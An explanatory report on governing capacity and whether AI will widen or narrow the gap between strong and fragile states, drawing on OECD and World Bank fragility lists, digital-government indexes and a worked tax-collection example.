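# Will Advanced AI Widen the Gap in Governing Capacity Between Strong and Fragile States?

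## What governing capacity is and which states lack it

Governing capacity, which researchers usually call state capacity, is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. To collect a tax that parliament has passed, for example, a government needs records, trained officials and some way of making people pay. Governments differ greatly in how much of this they have. They have begun to use artificial intelligence for such work, and development agencies disagree about whether it will help weak governments catch up with strong ones or leave them further behind.

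The modern idea of governing capacity owes much to the sociologist Michael Mann, who in 1984 distinguished two kinds of state power. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without negotiating with anyone outside it. A dictator may be able to jail any critic in the capital but be unable to run a school two hundred kilometres away. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), by the political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman, bases its definition on infrastructural power and excludes despotic power because the latter describes a country's political regime. Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) similarly defines governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic.

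Capacity also differs from how much a government tries to do. A government that runs no rural clinics may be unable to run them, or it may have chosen to spend the money elsewhere. In 2004 Fukuyama described this as the difference between a state's strength and its scope. His example was the United States, whose government takes on relatively few tasks but enforces its laws very effectively within that scope.

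Hanson and Sigman divide capacity into three dimensions, and an ordinary task shows what each involves.

Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. To collect a property tax, a city has to know which buildings exist and who owns them. Someone must value each building and deliver a bill to the owner, the collector must hand over the money, and a court must enforce the bill if the owner ignores it. A duty on imports is much easier to collect because officials can charge it when goods arrive at the port. For this reason, Hanson and Sigman treat heavy reliance on trade taxes as a sign of weak administration.

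Administrative capacity is the ability to run services and keep records. To pay a pension, a ministry has to know who has reached the qualifying age, get the right sum every month to people who may live a day's travel from a bank, and notice when they die. Most of this is record keeping, and a ministry with poor records may keep paying pensions to people who have died or refuse one to a widow whose birth nobody registered.

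Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order by force. A lorry can drive from the port to a market town on a road the state polices without paying armed men at a barrier. Policing the road takes patrols with fuel and wages, and enough force to deter rivals. Army size is a poor measure of coercive capacity, because some countries keep order with hardly any soldiers, and a large army may be a sign of a war that is weakening the state.

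The three depend on one another. Taxes pay the police, tax collectors need safe roads, and both need records. Hanson and Sigman fitted statistical models to 21 indicators covering 1960 to 2015. Only the model with a single underlying dimension converged reliably, and they concluded that the three are hard to separate in practice. Their finding doesn't cover later years, and a new technology could still raise one dimension without raising the others, for example if a police force acquires cameras while the pension office keeps its paper ledgers.

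### How the OECD and the World Bank class fragile states

Two institutions publish the classifications that most people mean when they call a state fragile. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity in the state, the wider system or communities to manage, absorb or mitigate that risk. According to its *Research and methodology*, OECD analysts score 177 countries and territories on 56 indicators in six dimensions: economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal. They then apply principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measures into a few summary scores, first within each dimension and then across all six. This gives each country or territory a single score, with −1.18 or below meaning high fragility and −2.7 or below meaning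 extreme fragility.

These cut-offs follow natural gaps in the data, so they can shift slightly between editions. The 2025 edition uses data from 2023 or earlier, and the OECD estimates missing figures from the 15 most similar countries. Missing figures are presumably most common for states with the weakest statistical offices.

The OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) lists 61 contexts with high or extreme fragility, 43 high and 18 extreme. They hold 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, and 72% of the world's extreme poor. The group changes slowly, and 50 of the 56 contexts on the OECD's 2016 list are also on the 2025 list. The OECD used the term "fragile states" from 2005, switched to "fragile contexts" in 2016, and dropped the label in *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) on the grounds that all countries have some fragility and that many people find the label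 insensitive. "Fragile state" is still commonly used for the most fragile countries.

The World Bank uses its classification for its own operations, including staffing, budgets and reporting. Until June 2026 it kept a single list. The last version, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, has 38 entries, 21 under conflict and 17 under institutional and social fragility. In July 2026 the Bank replaced it with two lists, described in *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026). The first names 24 countries where political violence is widespread, meaning that at least 20% of people live in provinces or districts with elevated conflict deaths, which the Bank counts from the public database ACLED. The second, the Institutional Fragility List, covers countries that can borrow from the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, and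 that score below 3.0 on the Country Policy and Institutional Assessment (CPIA), the Bank's rating of policies and institutions. A country can appear on both lists.

The World Bank's new strategy for fragile settings (2026) explains why it replaced its old list, which relied on the previous year's deaths and ratings. Some countries with fairly good ratings had deteriorated sharply, while small island states kept scoring low for reasons that may never lead to violence. The new approach still leaves out countries whose main problem is organised crime, because the Bank has no expertise in law enforcement. The Bank also keeps its assessment of which countries are at risk of conflict confidential, for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country's absence from the public list is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

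The OECD and the Bank classify some countries differently. The table compares the OECD's 2025 classes with the Bank's last combined list.

| Country | OECD class, 2025 | World Bank list, fiscal year 2026 | Main factors in the OECD's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Medium to low | Listed (conflict) | Severe security fragility, offset by political, societal and human resilience |
| Rwanda | High | Absent | Worsening political and societal scores |
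| Malawi | High | Absent | Severe human fragility, with declines in four other dimensions |
| Madagascar | Extreme | Absent | Severe human, environmental and societal fragility |
| Libya | Extreme | Listed (institutional) | Severe societal fragility and declines in several dimensions |

The Bank listed Ukraine because of the war, but the OECD found that the country had stayed resilient in most other respects and had even strengthened its cybersecurity. Madagascar, by contrast, has no large war. Its score fell partly because of environmental damage, which is weak evidence of how well its officials collect taxes.

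Neither scheme measures governing capacity. The Bank's institutional list probably comes closest, since three of the CPIA's component ratings (for revenue collection, budget management and public administration) are among the indicators that Hanson and Sigman use. But it covers only countries that qualify for IDA, so a richer state cannot appear on it even if its institutions work badly. Researchers who want to compare capacity use dedicated indexes.

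The choice of list also changes the apparent size of the problem. *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, by Hill, Khadan and Selcuk, puts the population of the 39 economies on an earlier World Bank list at more than 1 billion, about half the OECD's figure.

### Fragile, poor and authoritarian are different things

Most of the OECD's 61 contexts are not among the world's poorest countries. The OECD's *Methodological notes* (2025) list 34 middle-income contexts, 26 low-income contexts, and Venezuela, which has no income classification.

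Whether a poor state counts as stable depends on the measure. The ASPNR's *Low income countries*, a medical society's copy of the World Bank's income groups, lists 25 economies with a national income of $1,135 or less per person. Nine of them, including Malawi, Rwanda, Togo and Uganda, are not on the Bank's list of fragile states for fiscal year 2026. On the OECD's scale, nearly all low-income economies are fragile. Two of its six dimensions are economic and human conditions, so a very poor country has little chance of scoring well.

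Authoritarian governments can have strong or weak governing capacity, and Mann's distinction helps explain why. Russia has stepped up repression of dissent since it invaded Ukraine, and its political and societal scores have worsened. But its government can tax, conscript and police, and the OECD still places it in the medium-to-low fragility class. Eritrea, also a dictatorship, was on the institutional half of the World Bank's list.

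The OECD warns in the executive summary of *States of Fragility 2025* that autocracies are less resilient than people often assume, and many of the countries whose fragility has fallen most since 2015 had recently become democracies. Part of that pattern arises because the OECD's fragility scale includes political scores. Rwanda moved into the high-fragility class in 2025 mainly because its political and societal scores worsened, even as its economic and human scores improved. That move is weak evidence about whether the Rwandan government can carry out its decisions.

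### What AI can do in an office

As of December 2026, a government office can use three kinds of AI. Predictive AI forecasts or classifies. It can rank a million tax returns by how likely each is to understate income, so that inspectors start with the most suspicious. Generative AI produces text, images or speech on request. It can draft a letter to a taxpayer, summarise a long case file, translate a form into a local language or answer a caller's question. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. In a hypothetical pension office, an agent could open an application, look the applicant up in the civil register, find two conflicting birth dates, write to ask for the missing document and queue the payment for an official to approve. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a progression from prediction to generation to the autonomous execution of complex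 tasks in only a few years. It attributes most of the visible gains in public services so far to predictive AI. The pension agent's work would also be only as reliable as the civil register, and many states have a poor one.

### Two rival claims

The dispute about whether AI will widen the gap is largely a dispute about where AI adds most.

The divergence claim is that AI helps governments most where institutions, data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) already exist. A tax office with clean digital records can have a better audit list within weeks, while an office with paper ledgers has to digitise them first. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) holds a version of this view, and its Asia-Pacific office compares AI with the steam engine in *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). In 1800 there was almost no income gap between the world's regions, but by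 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead.

The UNDP expects AI to work in a similar way through two gaps. The capability gap is the head start of countries that already have electricity, broadband, skills and AI firms. The vulnerability gap arises because job losses and other harms tend to fall on the people least prepared for them. As a cautionary example, the UNDP cites One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to schools without trained teachers, local content or reliable connections, so many went unused. The UNDP's evidence concerns incomes, jobs and internet access more than how governments work, so applying it to governing capacity requires a further inference.

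The lifeline claim is that AI adds most where skilled staff are scarcest. An AI tool that reads X-rays, for example, may help a district with no radiologists far more than a hospital with ten. The name comes from Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, who is quoted in the Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) as saying that AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline". The Bank regards AI as especially valuable where trained professionals, reliable records and public capacity are in short supply. It argues that poor countries do not need large models or big data centres, because small, cheap tools can reach people by text message or on a basic phone.

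The Bank's case rests partly on how fast AI is spreading. It estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But middle-income countries are not the weakest ones, and private use of a chatbot is very different from a working government service.

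Both institutions qualify their claims. The World Bank warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries unless governments act, and the UNDP accepts that poor countries could use AI to leap ahead. They disagree about what is likely to happen by default, and much of the answer depends on how a shortage of skilled people affects the use of AI. If the lifeline claim is right, AI can do the work of an accountant whom a district office never managed to hire. The divergence claim implies that the office needs an accountant before it can use the AI, because somebody has to supply the records, notice the errors and act on the results.

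## Choosing a measure of the gap

Before testing the divergence claim or the lifeline claim, an analyst has to choose what to measure, which countries to compare, when to start, and how to calculate the gap between two countries' figures. Any of these choices can reverse the answer, and an analyst who makes them after seeing the data can usually find the trend they expected.

Whether the gap is growing or shrinking can depend on how it is measured. The absolute gap is the difference between two states' capacity, and the ratio gap is the stronger state's capacity divided by the weaker's. For example, if a strong state's tax revenue per person rises from $8,000 to $9,000 over ten years while a weak state's rises from $100 to $150, the absolute gap grows from $7,900 to $8,850, but the ratio falls from 80 to 60. Although the weak state's revenue has grown much faster, it has only $50 more to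 spend on each person, while the strong state has $1,000 more. The ratio suits questions about whether weak states are catching up, and the absolute gap suits questions about what each government can pay for, including the engineers both would like to hire.

A ratio also needs a scale with a true zero. Tax revenue has one, but many capacity scores don't. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) rates 102 developing countries from 0 to 10, where zero is the lowest score any country had in any year, usually Somalia's. The ratio of Singapore's score to Somalia's is therefore meaningless, and only the absolute gap is usable.

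### Three kinds of measure

Outcome measures track what governments get done. The simplest is tax as a share of GDP, which covers extractive capacity. It misleads where one oil company pays most of the revenue, since collecting it takes few officials, and where a government chooses to keep taxes low. GDP is also a rough estimate in states with weak statistical offices, and an upward revision lowers the tax share even though revenue hasn't changed.

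As of July 2026, the public data site Our World in Data (2026) had no figures after 2015 for Hanson and Sigman's index, so the index can provide a baseline from before the AI boom but no later data.

Researchers also infer capacity from social outcomes. Brambor et al., in *The Lay of the Land*, cite the political scientist Soifer, who used vaccination rates, violent crime and the share of people in formal work. But Andrews and colleagues point out that better technology or higher incomes may improve outcomes such as health and schooling while state capability stagnates. AI makes this problem worse. If a charity's phone chatbot helps mothers decide when to go to a clinic, infant deaths may fall even though the health ministry is no better at its job.

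A cleaner test compares how well countries carry out the same policy. Andrews and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economist Alberto Chong and three colleagues mailed ten letters to deliberately wrong addresses in each of 159 countries. All had signed the same postal convention, which requires them to send such letters back within 30 days. Within 90 days, Finland, Norway and Uruguay had returned every letter, and 25 countries had returned none. The poorest quarter of countries returned fewer than one in ten.

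Digital-government indexes score the systems a government has, or reports having. The two main ones are the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index and the United Nations E-Government Development Index, which combines online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital (schooling and literacy).

Readiness indexes score inputs and plans. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, which rates 193 governments from 0 to 100. *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (Alalaq, 2025) describes the 2023 edition as covering the government's AI strategy and rules, the country's technology sector, and its data and infrastructure. Publishing a strategy therefore raises a government's score. Half the AI strategies launched or announced in 2023 came from low- and middle-income countries, so this part of the readiness gap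 could narrow without any government office working better.

Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, treat readiness as a stock of inputs, separate from state capacity. They tested whether higher readiness, or a first national AI strategy, was followed by better digital government and broadband between 2019 and 2023, and found small, statistically uncertain effects.

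| Kind of measure | What it captures | Lag | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax as a share of GDP | Revenue raised | A year or two | Oil income, tax policy, poor GDP estimates |
| Hanson and Sigman's index | Extractive, administrative and coercive capacity together | Ends in 2015 | Partly rests on survey judgements of bureaucracies |
| GovTech and UN indexes | Systems, portals and laws; the UN index adds networks and schooling | Two or three years between editions | Counts what exists more than what people use |
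| Oxford Insights index | Strategies, rules, technology sector, data | About a year | Rewards plans |

Studies differ on how closely the readiness indexes agree. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found that five sources measured much the same thing, with a reliability score of 0.93 out of 1. But two of the five, the UN index and a count of broadband subscriptions, aren't specific to AI, and the study excluded some conflict-torn countries because of missing data. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indexes that found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent. With agreement that low, a fragile state's rank may depend heavily on which index an analyst picks.

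### What the GovTech Maturity Index shows

The GovTech index is the most useful of these for watching AI's effect, because it includes nearly every country and covers the records and systems that AI tools need. According to the World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025), it uses 48 indicators to score four components, which it averages on a scale from 0 to 1: core government systems, online services, citizen engagement, and enablers such as laws, strategies and digital skills. For the 2025 edition, officials in 158 economies answered a survey, and Bank staff gathered data on the other 39 from public sources.

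| Income group | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.706 | 0.733 | +0.027 |
| Upper-middle | about 0.55 | 0.604 | about +0.05 |
| Lower-middle | 0.505 | 0.529 | +0.024 |
| Low | 0.323 | 0.300 | −0.023 |
| World | 0.552 | 0.589 | +0.037 |

The gap between high-income and low-income economies widened on both definitions, with the difference rising from 0.383 to 0.433 and the ratio from about 2.2 to 2.4. However, upper-middle-income economies gained on the richest, and lower-middle-income ones roughly kept pace. On this evidence, the poorest states are falling behind all the others, which is a narrower finding than a general split between rich and poor states.

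Of the 39 economies that the World Bank classifies as fragile or conflict-affected, 33 are in the bottom two of the index's four score groups, including 19 in the lowest. Only two, Kosovo and Ukraine, are in the top group.

Basic systems have also got worse in some fragile states. Over three years, payroll systems declined in about 11% of all economies and personnel systems in about 10%, mostly in fragile settings, while each improved in only about 6%. A ministry that can't match its payroll against a staff register lacks the data an AI tool needs to look for suspicious payments.

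Part of the decline may come from how the World Bank collects its data. Twelve of the 39 fragile economies didn't answer its survey, compared with 27 of the other 158. When an economy doesn't answer, staff rely on public sources and will miss a system that no website mentions. The Bank suspects this happened to some of the 11 economies that dropped a group, five of which hadn't answered. The direction of the change is worrying, but its size is uncertain, because there are only 26 low-income economies and a few such cases could account for much of the 0.023 fall.

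#### Why the top and bottom groups mislead

The headline comparison in the 2025 results is between the top and bottom score groups. The difference between their averages rose from 0.677 to 0.722, which the World Bank takes as a sign of a widening digital divide. But economies are grouped by the score itself, and 40 of them changed group between the two editions.

An illustrative bottom group shows the problem. Three countries score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.24, an average of 0.163. Each then improves by 0.02. The best of them now scores 0.26, which is above the 0.25 threshold, so it moves up a group. The two left behind average 0.145. The bottom group's average has fallen although every country in it improved. (Promotion pulls the top group's average down too, since newcomers enter near its lower limit, so the bias can run in either direction.)

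A fixed set of countries avoids this. The World Bank (2025) publishes the data behind the index as a spreadsheet, so anyone can follow the same states from one edition to the next. A set chosen by something other than the score works best, such as the Bank's list of fragile states as it stood in 2022. A set of the lowest scorers would include some countries that scored badly by chance, and their recovery in the next edition would look like catching up.

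The comparison should start in 2022, because the 2020 edition drew on government websites and mostly recorded formal rules. It should also leave out the indicator for online customs services, because the Bank changed the indicator's definition and 62% of economies then appeared to improve.

#### The UN index points the other way

The least developed countries' average score on the UN index rose by 16% between 2024 and 2026, and Africa's rose by 10.5%, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The world average rose by 4.6%, from 0.6382 to 0.6675. The absolute gap between the least developed countries and the world average must have narrowed too, since a 16% rise from any starting score above about 0.18 exceeds the world's gain of 0.029.

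The two results can both be right. The periods differ, and "least developed" and "low-income" are different lists. More importantly, two of the UN index's three components measure networks and schooling. Connectivity is improving in every region and income group, according to *The ICT Development Index 2026* (2026) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Phone companies do much of that work, so poor countries may be getting online faster while their governments' payrolls and staff registers deteriorate. The UN index would show only the improvement. Still, about 87% of Africans live in countries below the world average, and the United Nations (2024) projected that Africa would not close the digital gap by 2030 even on the most optimistic assumptions.

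### Form without function

All these indexes can be distorted by what Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that its own don't work. They argue that an organisation can earn support through results or by resembling an accepted model, and that donors often reward resemblance.

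An aid mission in the Solomon Islands spent millions of dollars on a courthouse that judges used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, researchers found in 1996 that 48% of teachers were absent from rural schools in the states they surveyed. The government then spent heavily on buildings, hiring and training, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure was again 48%.

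Mozambique shows how to detect the problem. The government had passed new financial laws and installed a modern payment system, and on a standard donor assessment it scored higher than every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. When Pritchett and colleagues separated the ratings for rules and formal structures from those for actual practice, the formal ratings averaged a B and the practical ones a C. Ministry officials also said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

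Most indicators in the GovTech index record whether a system, law or strategy exists, and when World Bank staff asked about use, few economies had strong evidence. The Bank's *2025 GovTech Maturity Index Update* (2025) warns that the index is not meant to evaluate readiness or performance. A rise in a weak state's score may therefore be poor evidence that its capacity has grown. A fall is better evidence of decline where officials answered the survey themselves, because a government has little to gain from reporting that it has lost a system such as payroll.

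### How fast weak states have been catching up

Any effect of AI will come on top of an existing trend, which is discouraging for weak states. Pritchett and colleagues calculated each country's average yearly progress since independence and how long the country would need to reach Singapore's level at that pace. The 15 weakest countries would need 672 years on average. Haiti would need 1,768, Afghanistan 1,422 and Sierra Leone 180.

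The 2016 study used a lower threshold, a score of 6.5 out of 10, just above Uruguay's. Andrews and colleagues averaged three sets of ratings and measured how the average changed from 1996 to about 2012. Of the 102 developing countries, 49 had weak or very weak capability, and 36 of those were declining, so at that pace they would never reach the threshold. Among the 13 that were improving, only Niger, Guinea-Bissau and Liberia would reach it within 90 years. All three were rebounding from very low levels, and two had begun to decline again after 2006. Bangladesh would need 244 years and Uganda about 6,000.

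The long time estimates are fragile because they divide a large distance by a tiny growth rate. If Uganda had improved by just 0.01 points more per year, its estimate would fall from 6,000 years to a few hundred. One of the two sources for growth is also rescaled every year, so it measures a country's position relative to others and would miss an improvement that all countries shared. The arithmetic is a warning about pace, and the study states plainly that it is not a forecast.

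The finding that state capacity grows slowly is well supported. The fastest tenth of countries gained about 0.032 points a year or more, and at that rate even the strongest of the weak states would need 78 years to catch up. If AI helped a fragile state improve much faster than that for several years in a row, that would break with the record. A gap that kept widening would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because three-quarters of the weak states were already losing ground before governments had any of today's tools.

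### What reaches households

Albayaydh and Flechais compare national scores with people's experience at home. They mainly criticize a widely used model that rates countries' cybersecurity institutions, but they argue that the GovTech index also scores the state and treats the result as a stand-in for the protection people get. Jordan has a data protection law, but in their fieldwork there, household members and visitors often didn't know that smart devices were recording them and had no practical way to complain.

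They then read 15 published country reports based on the cybersecurity model, including those on Britain and Switzerland. Fourteen described clear gaps in public awareness, and twelve described complaint channels that existed on paper but that people rarely used or struggled to find. These problems appeared in both rich and poor countries. However, nine of the 13 reports on poorer countries clearly described people who could not afford or reach the technology, while neither of the two rich-country reports did.

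National scores make the gap between countries look smaller than it is if they overstate what people receive by more in poorer countries, as they seem to with cost. If the overstatement were the same everywhere, the measured gap would be about right. The evidence is thin. Most of the household interviews come from one country and concern privacy, and the reports were coded with AI help and without an independent second coder. The paper proposes short household surveys and "mystery shopper" tests, in which a researcher tries to lodge a complaint and counts the steps. The same methods would work for pensions or birth certificates.

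### Indicators to track

An analyst could follow these for one fixed set of fragile states and one of strong states, comparing each with its trend before 2020:

- **Tax as a share of GDP, without oil and mineral revenue.** A steady rise in fragile states that outpaces the strong ones would mean extractive capacity is catching up. A jump in a single year more often comes from a GDP revision or a new tax.
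- **Working payroll and personnel systems, from the GovTech data.** Further losses would support the divergence claim, since many AI tools need these records. Gains would show that the groundwork is returning, provided officials can also show that they use the systems.
- **The UN index's three components, taken separately.** If only the telecommunications score rises, people are getting connected and the government may be no more capable.
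- **Direct tests of performance, such as returned letters or the days it takes to pay a new pension.** Faster improvement in fragile states under unchanged rules would be the best evidence for the lifeline claim.
- **The share of entitled households that received their last payment in full and on time.** If this stays flat while the maturity scores rise, the government has probably acquired form without function.
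- **AI readiness scores.** A rise means more plans and inputs. Counts of AI contracts and licences come a step closer to actual use, and neither is evidence of capacity until the other indicators move as well.

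## Finding what limits a government's gains from AI

A government can buy an excellent AI tool and still collect no more tax. Most government tasks involve a series of steps, and AI usually improves only some of those steps. The others determine how much of the improvement reaches the treasury or the public.

### A tax office as a chain of steps

Suppose a tax office is looking for undeclared buildings. It has to detect each building, inspect it, assess the tax and collect the money. Some cases drop out at every step, so the yield (the share of all cases that end in payment) is the product of the shares that get through each of the four steps. In the illustrative figures below, AI improves detection by comparing aerial photographs with the tax register, and nothing else changes.

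| | Detected | Visited | Assessed | Collected | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state before AI | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Strong state with AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Weak state before AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Weak state with AI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The absolute gap widens from 0.42 to 0.58, while the ratio falls from about 22 to about 8, so supporters of either the divergence claim or the lifeline claim could cite this example.

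Detection improved by 0.6 in the weak state, twice as much as in the strong one. But the weak state collects payment in only one of every ten cases it detects (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4), while the strong state collects in about seven. Even if AI found every undeclared building, the weak state's yield would reach only 0.10. For AI to add as much yield there as in the strong state, the other three steps would each need a success rate of about 0.71.

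The change in the ratio depends only on the proportional improvement in detection, because the unchanged steps cancel out. Detection improves fourfold in the weak state and one and a half times in the strong one. A state that starts from almost nothing can therefore narrow the ratio quickly while still collecting very little.

The example favors the weak state by assuming that inspectors visit half of the detected buildings, however many there are. If there are 1,000 undeclared buildings and the office has fuel and staff for only 100 visits, it makes 100 visits whether AI finds 200 buildings or 800, and the yield stays at 0.02. AI could still help by picking the 100 most valuable buildings to visit. A strong state can also run short of inspectors, but it can hire more.

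*Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, a field experiment in an Indian state, shows that good detection can achieve little alone. The researchers trained a model on several years of tax returns to identify firms that existed only on paper. Inspectors then visited firms the model marked as suspicious, while a randomly chosen comparison group went uninspected. The model proved accurate in the field, yet the inspections brought no significant rise in enforcement. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* cites this kind of case to argue that accurate predictions have limited effect where agencies don't build them into their routines or where enforcement is underfunded.

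In France, by contrast, the main task was finding undeclared construction, because the country already had a property register, owners' addresses and a working collection system. In 2021 the tax authority began using AI to spot undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, and it recovered about €10 million in property tax. By 2023 it had extended the system to the whole country and to other undeclared construction, which generated €40 million in extra local tax within two years, more than the estimated cost.

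### What makes the gap widen or narrow

Improving the weakest step raises the yield most, and AI can change which step is weakest. Before AI, perfect detection would have multiplied the weak state's yield by five, and perfect collection by two and a half. Once AI has raised detection to 0.8, collection has the most room for improvement. Doubling the collected share from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.02 to the yield without AI and 0.08 with it, so AI quadruples the gain from ordinary reform of courts and payment systems.

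Economists know this structure from Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one weak link lowers the value of the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. They also show that automating one task may be profitable only if the employer automates others at the same time.

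The model concerns a single worker, but it suggests an advantage for strong states. A tax office with 200 officials who search for undeclared buildings can send them out as inspectors once AI does the searching, while an office that never had such officials has no one to reassign.

AI agents could add to that advantage. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can run in a row without a person in between. In this model, a modest improvement in AI can make a whole run of steps worth automating, so the gains are non-linear. An agent might assess a tax, send the bill and chase the payment in one run if an office's records are digital, but with paper files it would have to stop at each step while a clerk finds the folder.

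A government's gains also depend on whether AI replaces a scarce input or needs one. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the American think tank EIG, Gans draws on work by the economists Autor and Thompson and recommends asking how automation changes the expertise that the remaining tasks require. A tool that reads chest X-rays lowers that requirement. The World Bank counts fewer than 1,000 radiologists across all low-income countries, so such a tool can provide a service that many districts have never had. It still needs an X-ray machine, electricity and a clinic that can treat what it finds.

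An AI assistant that drafts audit reports is different, because someone has to notice when a fluent draft is wrong. If the office has no experienced auditor, the tool may only produce mistakes faster. Trials of AI in government include examples of both kinds, and the same tool can be either kind depending on who uses it.

Over a longer period, the result depends on whether the other steps improve. Suppose the weak state raises visiting, assessment and collection to 0.7 each over ten years, while the strong state's other steps stay the same. With AI, the weak state's yield reaches 0.27 and the absolute gap shrinks to 0.38, smaller than before either state had AI. The weak state's yield would reach only 0.07 with reform alone and 0.08 with AI alone.

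This long-run narrowing occurs partly because a share cannot exceed 1, which limits how far the strong state's share can rise. But real governments can use AI to take on new tasks, and the gap in revenue per person could keep growing.

AI might help improve the other steps. *AI needs to focus on the systems that drive development*, an essay from the International Growth Centre, a development research organisation, argues that carrying out policy is the binding constraint in much of the developing world. It suggests that AI could let governments see failures as they happen, for example by spotting a medicine shortage before clinics close. It also warns that AI aimed at whatever is easiest to measure will speed up activity without building capacity. The essay offers no measurements, so this benefit remains a hypothesis, but the warning fits the tax example well. Governments can easily buy detection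 tools and measure their results, and a minister can announce the number of buildings found long before anyone knows how many owners paid.

### Capabilities, concentration and complements

The World Bank organises its account of AI and development around three ideas.

The World Bank is optimistic mainly because of what AI can do. AI can let less experienced people do jobs that used to require more expertise, shift tasks such as reading medical scans from specialists to other staff, and help existing staff get more done.

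A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, control the most advanced models, chips and data centres. The largest American firms expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which no poor government can match. Most don't need to, because they can use or modify models that others have paid for, but this makes them dependent on suppliers they do not control.

The World Bank divides complements, the things a technology needs to work, into two groups. Customisation complements fit a tool to the place where it is used, and include local data and people who can adapt a model. When a group linked to Oxford University trained a model on British hospital records to sort suspected COVID-19 patients, the model performed much worse on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where the patients were different. Deployment complements are what a tool needs anywhere, such as electricity,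 an internet connection, capable staff and clear rules.

In the tax example, the weak state's complements set the shares of cases that officials visit, assess and collect, and they also limit how far AI can improve detection. The example assumes AI raises detection to 0.8. If the register is missing half the properties, the software will flag thousands of owners who have done nothing wrong, and the real improvement may be much smaller. If detection rose only from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio between the two states would stay at about 22. With any smaller rise the ratio would grow, so poor records can reverse even the part of the result that favours the weak state.

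The World Bank gives reasons to expect complements to arrive slowly. Factories needed decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their layouts and routines. Infrastructure also tends to come last to the places that need it most. In many developing countries, state-owned utilities must sell power to rural households below the market price and then wait for the government to refund the difference. Each extra unit they sell there worsens their finances, so they ration supply. Less than half the population of low-income countries has electricity, and about a quarter has internet access.

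Fixing one shortage often exposes another. In Thai clinics, Google Health tested a tool that screens eye photographs for damage from diabetes. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training data. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours. Nurses read the medical histories of patients whose photographs the tool had rejected and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the disease.

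According to the World Bank, each earlier general-purpose technology widened the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used it, even as new technologies reached poor countries sooner. The Bank's evidence on complements thus supports the divergence claim more than its talk of a lifeline suggests. Its hope depends on governments building the complements they lack.

### Frontline tools and back-office tools

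What limits a government's gains depends on the kind of tool. Frontline tools serve thousands or millions of people, such as teachers, nurses and taxpayers. Each user needs a device, a connection, some training and a tool that works well in their language, so the cost grows with the number of users. Back-office tools can be run centrally by a small team of specialists, for example to forecast floods, assign court cases or choose which tax returns to audit. Most of their cost comes at the start, and they can cover a whole country without giving anyone a phone.

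Back-office tools therefore look like the better choice for a weak state, and the World Bank thinks they may be more feasible in the near term. But these tools need records that are complete, consistent and open to the agencies that use them. To train a fraud detector, an office also needs past cases that officials have correctly marked as fraudulent or honest. If inspectors have only visited shops in the capital, the system will learn little about fraud elsewhere. Many fragile states have been losing the payroll and personnel systems that would supply such records.

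Central tools also spread mistakes widely. The World Bank describes a Dutch case in which the tax authority's software for finding welfare fraud wrongly marked over 26,000 people as suspects from 2015 to 2019. People from migrant backgrounds were overrepresented, and some suspects lost their jobs or went bankrupt. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the system's bias and opacity, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. The error lasted for years even though the Netherlands has strong administrative capacity, and it could last much longer in a state without an independent parliament, press or courts.

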